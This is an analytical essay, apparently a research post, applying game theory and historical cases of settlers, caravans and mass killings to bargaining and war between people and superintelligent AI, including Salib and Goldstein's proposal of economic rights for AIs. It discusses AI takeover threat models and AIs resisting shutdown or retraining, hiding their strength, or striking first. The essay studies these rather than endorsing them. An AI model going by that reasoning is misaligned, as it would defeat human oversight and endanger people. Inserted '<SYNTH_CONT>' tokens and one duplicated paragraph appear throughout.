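Suppose AIs own 1 percent of all capital and people own the rest. If the AIs' capital grows by 30 percent a year and people's by 20 percent, AIs will own half of all capital after about 57 years, without any theft. People will be thousands of times richer than they were, but the AIs could outbid them for much of the land. The AIs' share would matter little if people wanted only things that machines can keep making more of.

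A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share to fall to roughly zero, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AIs would understand them better than human investors would. Trammell and Patel assume instead that everyone will be able to get good investment advice from AIs, which requires the advisers to be loyal to their clients.

People might also give up their property willingly. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults, who can easily change what children want. Laws protect children from some of this influence, and he suggests that people might need similar protection.

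That would complicate Trammell and Patel's tax. According to the second welfare theorem, a standard result in economics, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then leaving the rest to markets. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out conditions under which this would still work with superintelligent agents. People's rights must be stable, AIs must not manipulate anyone's preferences, and institutions must be able to verify what the AIs are doing. The last condition is especially hard to meet when the institutions are less capable than the agents they supervise.

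Kulveit describes a forecast that depends on ten such assumptions. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the forecast has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding. This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but many probably are not. For example, people's property, their tax system and the limits on AI ownership would all be more likely to survive if people kept control of their governments.

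Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the economic importance of workers. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that AI may give more people the ability to destroy, for instance by helping them make biological weapons. A commenter replies that such weapons mostly threaten humans, so they would give people less leverage as states came to run on machines. If the threat did work, states would have a reason to keep fewer people around.

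## Bargaining, war and agreements that cannot be enforced

In Thompson's third game, people can do nothing to a superintelligence that robs them. If they can still fight, both sides have something to lose, because war destroys things they both want. Economists find war puzzling because the two sides could instead divide everything according to their chances of winning, share what the war would have destroyed, and both end up better off.

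*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) illustrates the puzzle with two evenly matched sides. Suppose war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning the rest. Each side would then get, on average, 40 percent of the original resources from war, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. These splits make up the bargaining range.

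A bargaining range exists even when the sides are very unequal. If an AI has a 95 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of resources, fighting is worth 76 percent to the AI and 4 percent to people. Both sides would rather accept any split that leaves people with between 4 and 24 percent than fight. But the range is only as wide as the share of resources that war would destroy. A superintelligence that was certain to win, and would destroy only 1 percent of resources, would never leave people more than 1 percent.

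### The paradox of power

Each side's chance of winning depends partly on how much it puts into fighting. *The Paradox of Power* (1991), by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, models two sides that each divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they split it. In the simplest version, a side that makes a third of the total fighting effort gets a third of the pool.

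Suppose an AI has 70 units of resources and people have 30. In equilibrium, each side spends a quarter of the combined total, 25 units, on fighting. The AI uses its other 45 units to produce and people use their other 5, and each side gets 25, half of the resulting 50. People start with less than half as much as the AI and end up with the same amount, which is Hirshleifer's paradox. Both sides would be better off respecting each other's property, since people would keep 30 and the AI 70.

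The richer side gains no advantage because its extra output goes into the shared pool. Moving one more unit from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one unit, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. When the shares are equal, both sides lose the same amount, so they stop at the same level of fighting effort.

The two sides end up equal only if the poorer one has at least a quarter of the combined resources. Suppose the AI has 9,900 units and people have 100. People put all 100 into fighting, the AI puts in 900, and people get a tenth of the remaining 9,000. That gives them 900 units, nine times what they started with. This hard-to-believe result comes from assuming that shares are proportional to effort. If shares depended on the fourth power of effort, a small lead in fighting would count for much more, and people would end up with about 82 units.

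Hirshleifer's result also weakens if one side fights more efficiently. Suppose each side has 50 units, but one unit of the AI's effort counts as much as 100 units of people's. People then put about 45 of their units into fighting, the AI puts in fewer than 5, and people get about 4.5 of the 50 units the two sides produce. If the AI's effort counts 10,000 times as much, people get about 0.5. Extra effort can make up for a lack of wealth much better than for a lack of ability. The model assumes that both sides survive to collect their shares, which is not true of a war of extermination.

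### Why rational parties fight anyway

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the standard reasons why two sides may fight even when both would prefer a deal. One side may have private information, the prize may be impossible to divide, or one side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the deal.

Private information matters most when one side doesn't know how strong the other is. Suppose war destroys 20 of 100 units of resources and the AI's chance of winning is either 50 or 90 percent, but only the AI knows which. War is worth 40 units to a weak AI and 72 to a strong one. If people offer 72, they always get peace and keep 28. If they offer 40, a weak AI accepts and people keep 60, but a strong AI fights, which leaves people with 8 on average. People who think both cases equally likely expect 34 from the low offer, so they choose it over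 a certain 28 and accept a 50 percent chance of war. The higher offer is better for them only if they think the chance that the AI is strong is above about 62 percent.

A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak AI would announce the same thing. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that such failures are especially likely between people and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people cannot interpret the inner workings of AI systems, and the two sides analyse information differently. An AI might also have reason to hide its strength if it expected people to attack a rival that was growing too strong.

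Some prizes may be impossible to divide, such as the sole right to decide whether an AI keeps running. The parties can often get around this with a payment or a lottery. If the whole prize is worth 100, a fair lottery is worth 50 to each side, while war is worth 40. But whoever loses the lottery has nothing and could still fight for an expected 40. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because the loser cannot credibly promise to accept the result.

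### The commitment problem

Suppose a prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period decides who gets it in both. People would win a war with probability 0.6 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second, because the AI is growing stronger. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

People and an AI can share a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 and the winner takes the prize for the remaining periods. People would win with probability 0.6 in the first period but only 0.1 in the second. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to people and 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the AI. A peaceful deal that gave people 1.2 and the AI 0.8 would be better for both. The AI could offer people the whole prize in the first period and 0.2 in the second. But in the second period the AI could keep everything, because fighting would then be worth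 only 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 to people. By backward induction, people expect at most 1.0 from waiting, so they attack now, although neither side is hostile or mistaken about anything.

This assumes that the AI sets the terms in the second period. If people could make the final offer, they could demand 0.2, because war would then be worth only 0.8 to the AI. Waiting would be worth up to 1.2, and they would not fight. An institution that could guarantee people more than 0.1 of the second prize would also keep the peace. Other changes have the same effect, even if the AI sets the later terms:

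| Change to the example | War now, for people | Waiting, at most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.0 | War |
| People's later chance of winning is 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | Peace |
| People's present chance of winning is 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |
| War costs each side 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

Goldstein expects AI to make such shifts in power unusually sharp, because its capabilities may improve rapidly and in jumps. He proposes capping those improvements, which in the example would keep people's later chance of winning from falling so far. He also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, designing AI systems to be similar to humans, and letting them take part in democratic politics.

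His other source of commitment problems is a lack of focal points, obvious lines that each side expects the other to respect without negotiation. Human enemies have sometimes kept wars limited by stopping at a river or not using poison gas. People and AIs might not find the same lines obvious, which would make a small conflict harder to contain.

### A prisoner's dilemma between people and AIs

The philosopher Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that writers on AI risk had neglected the danger that an AI might come to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. Salib and Goldstein build their model around the same fear, but in their version humans and AIs each fear the other.

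The analysis covers AIs of "moderate" power, which have roughly human abilities, give or take a wide margin. It leaves out weaker AIs, which people can reliably control, and much stronger ones, which could overpower humanity at little risk and would need nothing from it. A superintelligence is not necessarily in the last group, because it might still gain from trade.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. An AI that shares 80 percent of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40 percent, so the owner has a reason to shut down or retrain the second one. That AI has a reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after either. If it resists, the state will probably side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disarm everyone who might intervene. Each side also has a reason to make its attack permanent, because a half-beaten enemy could retaliate. The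 payoffs are:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with the same structure as the earlier arms game, so both sides attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a surprise attack yields more than peace and that attacking is better than being caught defenceless. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

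If the two sides already depend on each other, peace can be worth more to each than a successful attack. Suppose the AI runs people's power grids and people maintain its data centres, so that a successful attack is worth only 2,500 and peace is worth 3,500. Each side then prefers peace if it expects the other to keep it. But if only people are dependent, and a successful attack is still worth 4,000 to the AI, the AI attacks whatever people do. People foresee this and attack too.

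A new AI might need its developer's computers and engineers at first, then gradually find other suppliers. Peace would be possible only while the AI remained dependent, which is another commitment problem. The two sides could try to prolong the dependence, for example by releasing computing power to the AI in stages and reserving some maintenance work for people. Reserving maintenance work would stop helping once robots could do it.

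### Economic rights for AIs

Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the AIs already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or needlessly retrained, while still letting people make them work mostly for human goals. In the example, an AI that obeys would then get 1,500 and people would get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

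This solution is fragile. People need more than 3,000 of the value of a one-sided attack and an obedient AI needs more than 1,000, so the solution fails if the attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The right is also a pure transfer from people to AIs, so AIs would expect people to withdraw it once it required them to give up a lot.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Ordinary contracts, such as one for an AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time, are small enough for courts to enforce.

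Without contracts, a sale between a person and an AI is a prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer would rather keep the money and the seller would rather keep the goods. If both cheat, each gets 1. If courts make cheating unprofitable, the sale goes through and each gets 3. That is far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends all trade, while people and AIs who keep trading will each have earned 5,001 after 1,667 sales.

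Owning property would also give AIs something to lose. Courts could fine them or ban them from certain markets, in proportion to the offence. Salib and Goldstein would use this power to forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, or from buying weapons and political influence. They would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. They think secrecy makes war more likely because each side finds it harder to judge the other's strength.

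They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they concern groups that have to go on living beside each other, so they are weak evidence about how a party would behave if it could replace its trading partner with machines.

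### How much trade does peace need?

The 1,667 trades do not guarantee peace. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by trading. If the total value of trade is 5,100 to each side, a side should attack once it thinks the other is more than 9 percent likely to do so. The threshold rises to 50 percent at 6,000 and 83 percent at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favour cooperation here. One of them, risk dominance, does so only when trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes over 2,000 trades.

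They leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but it can make peace impossible however long trade continues. With a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 3,000. Trade beats an attack only if the factor is above 0.9994. If trades happen daily, this is an easy condition to meet, equivalent to a factor of about 0.80 a year, but if they happen once a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough. The important quantity is therefore the value of each year's trade relative to what one side could seize.

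An attacker in the model gets 5,000 in total no matter how long it has been trading, as if war wiped out its earlier earnings. This assumption matters in the appendix, where Salib and Goldstein solve a three-round version. Each round of cooperation is worth 4, and a surprise attack is worth 10 in total. Both sides cooperate because cooperating to the end is worth 12.

If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, attacking in the last round would be worth 8 + 10 = 18. Both sides would attack in that round and, by backward induction, in the first. Peace can still last in a game with no known end, but only if both sides expect enough future trade. An AI that had already made a million profitable trades with people would still attack if it expected too few more.

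The model also caps the winner's payoff at 5,000, while the gains from trade can grow without limit. But a victorious AI could use the seized land and machines to produce more every year, as Thompson's superintelligence could.

### Would the gains from trade last?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people run out of things to sell. People could trade resources at first, but eventually they would have only their labor to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage here. Like Noah Smith, they accept that it protects people only while AIs are short of computer chips rather than energy, which people also need to live.

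They also argue that human work could become more valuable to AIs as AIs improve, because an AI's time is worth more when it is better at its favourite task. In their example, an AI wants to find prime numbers and can pay people to maintain its servers. Suppose a repair would take the AI one hour of chip time, in which it could find 1,000 primes, so hiring a person saves it 1,000 primes. If the AI becomes twice as good at finding primes, the saving doubles to 2,000. The value of every chip it could seize by force also doubles, so trade is no more attractive relative to war. If the AI also becomes ten times faster at repairs, the saving falls to 200 primes, and trade becomes a much weaker reason for peace.

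A steady decline in the value of trade can make the bargain fail even if people always have something to sell. If the value of each trade starts at 3 and halves every 500 trades, all future trade is worth a total of about 2,165, less than half of what an attack yields. In this example, peace is worth keeping only if the value of each trade takes at least 1,155 trades to halve.

Salib and Goldstein suggest slowing the decline by banning improvements to AI in the jobs people do best, and by developing human skills that complement AI. The ban would deprive people of the benefits of better AI in those jobs. It would also be hard to enforce across countries, because each would gain by letting its own AIs improve.

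### Who could check a promise?

Courts can check whether an AI has delivered a vaccine, but it is much harder to check whether it is secretly building weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would require AIs to record how they use computing power and to share copies of themselves with regulators. A copy is of limited use if, as Goldstein points out, people cannot interpret it. Hadfield and Koh imagine AIs that can read each other's source code. Such AIs might find it easier to make binding agreements among themselves than with people.

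An AI would also have trouble checking people's promises, because a future legislature could repeal its rights. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, before AIs are dangerous. People could still force such AIs to work for nothing, so giving them rights would be a costly signal that people mean to cooperate. But they also say an early grant is safe because people would override the rights if AIs did something frightening. An AI that could foresee this would have less reason to trust the signal. Its property would be safe only until people felt threatened, which might happen simply because the AI was growing richer.

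Deterrence requires less trust. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. If victory is worth 100 to an AI that wants only chips, and trade is worth 50, a system that denies it the chips more than half the time would be enough to deter it. A global switch for turning AIs off would also deter them, but it would make it easier for people to attack first, and so give AIs more reason to fear them. People would gain nothing by destroying chip factories first, so that threat is less provocative. The two sides would still have to agree on what counted as a takeover.

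### Would AIs come to own nearly everything?

Salib and Goldstein argue that economic rights would make an AI more dangerous only if it starts with moderate power, uses its rights to gain more, and gains so much that it no longer fears war or needs trade. They think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, conflict is practically certain without rights, so rights can at worst delay it. If the first dangerous AI is already far stronger than people, they think people will die whether or not it has rights.

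However, delaying a war can reduce people's chance of winning it. Suppose they would have a 60 percent chance now and a 10 percent chance later. Granting rights gives them a better chance of survival than fighting now only if peace is more than about 56 percent likely to last. If peace might have held without rights, for instance because the two sides already depended on each other, the case for granting them is weaker still.

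Nothing in the proposal stops AIs from accumulating most of the world's wealth. They could work around the clock, and an AI that could not legally copy itself could still buy more computing power. People might still become much richer, because Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to exchange things like medical discoveries, which they could provide easily, for human work. But if people's share of the world's wealth shrinks, their chance of winning a war may fall, which would weaken their bargaining power.

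Suppose people own 60 percent of all capital and AIs own 40 percent, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share. If AIs' capital grows by 30 percent a year and people's by 20 percent, people's share falls to about 58 percent after a year. With a decline this slow, the two sides might avoid war through yearly bargains in which AIs pay people enough to make waiting worthwhile.

Whether this works depends on how patient people are. With a discount factor of 0.95, the world's output for all time, if constant, is worth 20 years of output today. Leaving aside what the war would destroy, fighting now is worth 0.60 × 20 = 12 to people. If they wait, they can get at most this year's whole output plus what they could win by fighting next year. That is worth 1 + 0.95 × 0.58 × 20, or about 12.02, which is just enough to make waiting better than fighting now.

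With a discount factor of 0.97, people give the future more weight. Fighting now is worth 20, and waiting is worth at most about 19.8, so people attack. In this model, people who care more about their descendants are quicker to go to war, because they have more to lose from a slow decline. A tax that cut the growth of AIs' capital to 25 percent a year would raise the value of waiting to about 20.1 and make peace possible again. But a tax that took most of what AIs earn would also remove their reason to trade.

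## What historical encounters between unequal parties show

Native Americans were losing power relative to the United States in the nineteenth century. They faced the commitment problem because the United States could later break the promises it made them. Economists have used this history to study when a stronger party pays for what it wants and when it fights.

### Treaties and battles

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) starts with European settlers arriving with royal charters to land that tribes already controlled. Each side could press its claim or drop it, and if both pressed, they could negotiate or fight. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the theory is that this last choice depends on the relative costs of raiding and trading. Anything that lowers the cost of fighting, such as better weapons, should lead to more of it.

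Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles with Native American tribes over time. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short summary of their article, dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830 and adds that tribes at first often seemed willing to drop their claims when settlers moved in.

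Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the standing army. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. A standing army let them pass the cost of fighting to taxpayers, and they lobbied Washington to use it. It also created what the two economists call "a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare". Officers such as George Custer needed battles to win promotion.

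Suppose some land is worth 100 to the settlers and 100 to the tribe living on it. The two sides are evenly matched, and a war would cost each 20. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each side, so the tribe would sell for anything above 30 and the settlers would pay anything up to 70. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Situation | Least the tribe would accept | Most the settlers would pay | Outcome |
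|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 30 | 70 | Sale |
| Settlers would win 90 percent of the time | 0 | 30 | Sale at a low price |
| Taxpayers bear the settlers' war costs | 0 | 10 | Sale for almost nothing |
| Soldiers and suppliers, who help decide, gain 15 from a war | 0 | Nothing | War |

In this example, greater strength and cheaper fighting lower the price without causing a war. The war comes when people who profit from fighting help decide whether to fight. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on treaty prices, Wood (1992) concluded from the historical record that the government used its military strength to pay less for land.

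The army explanation fits the dates only roughly. Thomas DiLorenzo, in an essay for the Independent Institute, places the change from militia to standing army in 1865, but battles had outnumbered treaties since the 1840s. Reason's account places it in the Mexican War of the 1840s, which fits better. But the army was already on the frontier by then. Robert Wooster, in a guide to the historical literature, recommends a history of its work there that begins in 1783. If the army caused the shift from treaties to battles, it must have done so through its growth or its political influence, because it had existed all along.

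The counts are also an imperfect measure of violence. A count based on army records would understate violence in the early decades, when settlers and militias did more of the fighting. Congress voted in 1871 to ratify no more treaties, so a treaty count of zero after that date reflects that rule as well as choices on the frontier.

Militias were not reliably peaceful either. DiLorenzo blames the federal government for most frontier violence and cites the 1864 massacre of Cheyennes at Sand Creek as an example. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010) replies that the attackers were local men who had volunteered for 100 days. The Cheyennes were camping under army protection, and an army inquiry condemned the killing. This weakens the idea that people who do their own fighting prefer to negotiate, since they risk little by attacking a camp that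 expects no attack.

### Violence before the sale

The sharpest objection from other economists to "raid or trade" is that the two were never separate choices. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model a game in four steps. The settlers choose a level of violence, the Indigenous people choose how much to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the Indigenous people accept or reject it, with rejection leading to war.

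The settlers in this model use violence to make the land cheaper. In the evenly matched example, the tribe would not sell for less than 30. Suppose the settlers first spend 5 driving away the game that the tribe hunts, which reduces the value of fighting to the tribe from 30 to 10. The settlers can then buy the land for 10, spending only 15 in total. A count of treaties and battles would include this as one treaty and no battles.

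Their account of how this worked draws on *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, in which the legal scholar Eric Kades argued that the government took land in the cheapest way it could, through threats and through systematic settlement that thinned out game and spread disease. Land policies such as the Homestead Acts encouraged this settlement. Buffalo hunting later had the same effect on the Plains. DiLorenzo quotes General Philip Sheridan as saying that hunters should keep killing buffalo until they were gone, because nothing else would bring lasting peace.

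Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo offer another reason why war became more common as settlement moved west. A payment is worth less to people who do not depend on the buyer's economy. If the tribe values each unit of payment at half its worth to the settlers, the settlers have to pay 60 to give it the 30 it needs. At a quarter, they have to pay 120, more than the 70 they are willing to pay, so they fight. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest that western peoples may have depended less on settler goods or been more closely tied to their land. They support the model with historical examples but do not test it statistically, so they show that coercion can explain the pattern, but not how much of it coercion does explain.

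The stronger side also set the rules of the market. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court affirmed that only the federal government could acquire land from tribes. According to an Independent Institute article on the case, this protected tribes from dishonest land companies but prevented them from seeking higher offers. Thompson hoped that competition between superintelligences would protect people, but in this case the stronger side abolished competition by law.

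Some buyers defrauded the sellers. In 1851, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, about 6 cents an acre, and DiLorenzo reports that the government did not pay as agreed. After a crop failure in 1862 left them desperate for food, they tried to retake the land by force and lost within about a month. The sale would appear in a treaty count as a peaceful exchange.

Native American tribes have lost an estimated 98.9 percent of their historic land. Canopy Forum's *Order, Economy, and Legality* (2023) attributes most of the loss to legal techniques rather than open force. Models that treat expropriation as a single violent act leave out this process, in which a weaker party can lose nearly everything through contracts and court rulings that look lawful to the side that controls the courts. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (2022) argues that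 economic historians misunderstand American growth when they describe the country's land as abundant and leave out how it was obtained. A modeller makes the same mistake by counting seized land as part of the stronger side's endowment.

### Credit and tribute in west central Africa

Earlier economic models predicted that people who could neither punish raiders nor arm themselves would always be robbed. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) argues that villages in west central Africa found ways to avoid this in the second half of the nineteenth century. Thompson's game of payment in advance comes from this paper.

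Leeson's evidence comes from reports by about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. They described caravans of middlemen, usually about 70 or 80 people, who carried cloth, tobacco, gin and guns inland and brought back ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The caravans were often stronger than the villages because they controlled the supply of guns. They could also return to the coast with whatever they stole, while the villagers stayed where they were.

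The villagers kept little in stock and asked for payment in advance. The traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders paid elephant hunters for a set number of tusks and then waited months or years for delivery. The villagers preferred goods they would use up quickly, such as alcohol and tobacco, so that the traders could not come back and seize them. A trader who was owed ivory also had a reason to keep the hunter alive and to discourage other caravans from robbing him.

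The best evidence for this explanation is the timing. Angola prohibited the slave trade in 1836 and slavery in 1858, and traders turned from slaves to ivory, rubber and wax. Villagers could protect rubber from theft by leaving it in the forest until a buyer had paid for it, but they could not protect themselves from capture this way. If credit was a defence against theft, it should have spread as the slave trade declined. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the nineteenth century and often mentioned it in the second half. This is suggestive, but most of his sources date from the later period, so the earlier lack of mentions may partly reflect a shortage of reports.

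Credit could not protect villages whose wealth was in cattle or slaves. Suppose trade on credit is worth 50 to a caravan when the goods arrive, and raiding such a village is worth 35 now. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.8 values the trade at 40 and so trades, while one with a factor of 0.6 values it at 30 and so raids.

Leeson argues that villages dealt with this by demanding tribute before they would trade. A patient caravan gains 5 more from trading than from raiding, so it will pay up to 5 in tribute. These payments can cover the village's losses from raids only if most caravans are patient. If one caravan in five raids and each raid costs the village 12, a tribute of 3 from each of the other four covers the loss. If half of all caravans raid, the village would need 12 from each of the others, which is more than they would pay.

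Travellers' accounts show that trade took place, and by the end of the century remote producers supplied exports from Angola worth nearly $4 million a year. But Leeson has no count of raids to compare with the trade. Villages that caravans destroyed would have left few records, so the sources overrepresent villages whose defences worked. The defences could also be brutal. When a chief could not repay one trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats to settle the debt.

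The price villagers received depended on competition. Leeson reasons that a caravan with no rivals could have left them barely better off than they would have been without trade. Some did much better. One traveller complained that people who dealt constantly with the coast had so much cloth that they would sell nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

### When the weaker group has a claim on the wealth

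The caravans gained more by keeping the villagers alive, because they needed people to collect the rubber. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models the opposite situation, in which a group in power gains by killing another. It predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries with large incomes from natural resources, strong polarisation between groups, institutions that limit how unequally rulers can share those incomes, and low labour productivity.

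In a simplified example that combines these conditions, a country has 100 people, 60 in the ruling group and 40 in a weaker one. Oil brings in 1,000 a year, and the constitution entitles everyone to an equal share of 10. The ruling group takes a third of what each member of the weaker group produces.

Killing the weaker group would give the rulers another 400 a year in oil money, but they would lose the group's taxes. If each victim would have produced 15 a year, the lost taxes come to 200, and the rulers gain 200. If each would have produced 60, the lost taxes come to 800, and the rulers lose 400. Tripling the oil income makes killing profitable even in the second case, because each person's share of the oil money rises to 30 while the tax each victim would have paid stays at 20.

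Polarisation matters because a large rival group claims a large share. If the weaker group had only 5 members, killing them would free only 50 a year, and the threat of losing 150 a year to foreign sanctions would deter the rulers. If it had 40 members and low productivity, killing them would leave the rulers 50 a year better off even after the same sanctions.

The condition about institutions is the least intuitive, because a rule that guarantees the weaker group a share of the oil money gives the rulers a motive to reduce the number of people who can claim one. If the rulers could keep all the money anyway, killing would bring them no more of it and would lose them the taxes those people pay. A sharing rule protects people only if the institution that enforces it can also prevent killing.

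Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on data for whole countries and for individual ethnic groups, and the results supported the role of oil, gas and diamonds and of the other main factors. The comparisons between ethnic groups are less exposed to the objection that oil countries differ from others in many ways. But mass killings are rare, and governments that depend on oil often have weak courts and a history of civil war, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the oil. Most countries with the conditions that the study found make killing more likely do not have a mass killing in any given year, so it does not show that rulers kill whenever they would profit.

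### What carries over to a superintelligence

The value of the weaker side's labour matters in all of these cases. According to the economist Jennifer Roback, whom DiLorenzo quotes, the English found friendship with Native Americans useful because the fur trade was profitable and war was costly. Settlers who wanted farmland had no such reason to keep the peace. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo cite the historian Patrick Wolfe, who argued that settler colonialism "destroys to replace" because settlers want the land itself.

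A machine that needed people to mine ore and repair its equipment would resemble the fur traders. Once its robots could do this work, it would resemble the settlers. People might not be free even while the machine needed them. The caravans used large numbers of slaves as porters. After the Civil War, the railroad engineer Grenville Dodge proposed forcing Plains Indians to prepare the ground for the transcontinental railroad under army guard. The government rejected the plan, and the army went on to drive the Plains Indians from the route.

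The speed of the change matters too. In Anderson and McChesney's data, the United States took about half a century to go from mostly treaties to mostly battles. Weaker parties had time to adapt, and some did. The villages that Leeson studied had decades to learn what to keep in stock and which gifts to demand. People might have only a few years to learn how to deal with a superintelligence, and it could learn from their attempts much faster than the caravans learned from the villages.

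Disease helped human conquerors, but most of the models leave it out. Settlers spread infections that weakened tribes before any negotiation, and much of this harm was unplanned. A machine would not carry germs by accident, so contact with one would lack this source of colonial catastrophe. However, the machine would be immune to any disease it chose to release, which no human army has been.

Distance protected some weaker groups. Caravans had to walk inland, feed their porters and carry away what they took, so a raid on a poor village was not worth the journey. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo include a similar travel cost for settlers. A superintelligence connected to the world's computers and machines would already be present in most places it wanted to reach, so it would save little by leaving poor or remote people alone.

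The gap in ability was also much smaller than in the models of contact. Native Americans and African villagers were as intelligent as the people who robbed them, and their main disadvantages were in weapons, numbers and mobility. The caravans seldom sold guns to the villages, but a village that got them became harder to rob. Buying weapons would not close the gap in the same way if the other side's advantage were in thinking. The historical cases therefore probably understate how easily a superintelligence could win a fight or get around a defence such as keeping stocks low.

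Conquerors and conquered also had the same bodily needs. Settlers wanted land that people could live on, so the land they took remained habitable, and survivors could in principle live in the society that replaced theirs. The two peoples also intermarried, and John Ross, the chief of the Cherokees, was mostly of Scottish descent. A superintelligence might want the same land for a use that would leave it unfit for people, such as a solar farm.

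Belonging to the same species did not guarantee sympathy, but it did mean that some people on the stronger side objected. DiLorenzo quotes General William Tecumseh Sherman speaking of exterminating Native Americans, and other officers regarded them as subhuman. At Sand Creek, however, Captain Silas Soule ordered his company not to fire, and he later gave evidence against his commander. Someone shot him dead in Denver soon afterward, possibly because he had testified.

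Foreign opinion also restrained stronger parties. After the 1862 war with the Santee Sioux, Minnesota's authorities wanted to hang all 303 men whom military trials had condemned. According to DiLorenzo, Abraham Lincoln's administration feared that this would give European powers an excuse to help the Confederacy, and hanged 38 of them. A superintelligence would have a similar reason for restraint only if some rival were strong enough to hurt it and cared what happened to people.

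## Contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation

Distance protected some villages from caravan raids, and a civilisation from another star would have much farther to travel. Even light takes more than four years to reach Earth from the nearest other star. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that such a civilisation would still threaten human survival and would probably be a machine intelligence.

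He starts from the Copernican principle, the working assumption that nothing about Earth is special. He expects AI on Earth to start improving itself, quickly pass human ability, and become the single highest authority on the planet within about forty years of that. Over perhaps millions of years it would spread through the galaxy. If the same thing happens elsewhere, some civilisations went through it hundreds of millions of years ago, and anyone humanity meets is likely to be a superintelligence.

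Naudé thinks it almost certain that other civilisations exist, because the universe has roughly 7 × 10²⁰ rocky planets. But that conclusion also depends on the chance that a planet produces a civilisation, which nobody knows. If the chance is one in a billion, there are about 700 billion civilisations, but if it is one in 10²², there is only about a 7 percent chance of even one.

### The Dark Forest

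In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in a universe so old and large, nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations. In *The Dark Forest*, the novelist Liu Cixin answered that they are hiding. Each is like an armed hunter in a forest at night who shoots anyone he finds, because he cannot be sure that a stranger is peaceful, and a stranger who is weak today may soon have better weapons.

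Naudé models this as two small games, adapted from earlier work by Yasser. In the first, Earth chooses whether to broadcast a signal, and a hidden civilisation near the closest star chooses how to respond. The variable g, which is positive, is the value to that civilisation of never having to fear an attack from Earth.

| Earth | Aliens | Payoff to Earth | Payoff to aliens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts | Reply | 0 | 0 |
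| Broadcasts | Stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasts | Strike | −1 | g |
| Stays silent | Broadcast or stay silent | 0 | 0 |

If Earth broadcasts, the aliens strike, because g is more than 0. Earth foresees this by backward induction and stays silent.

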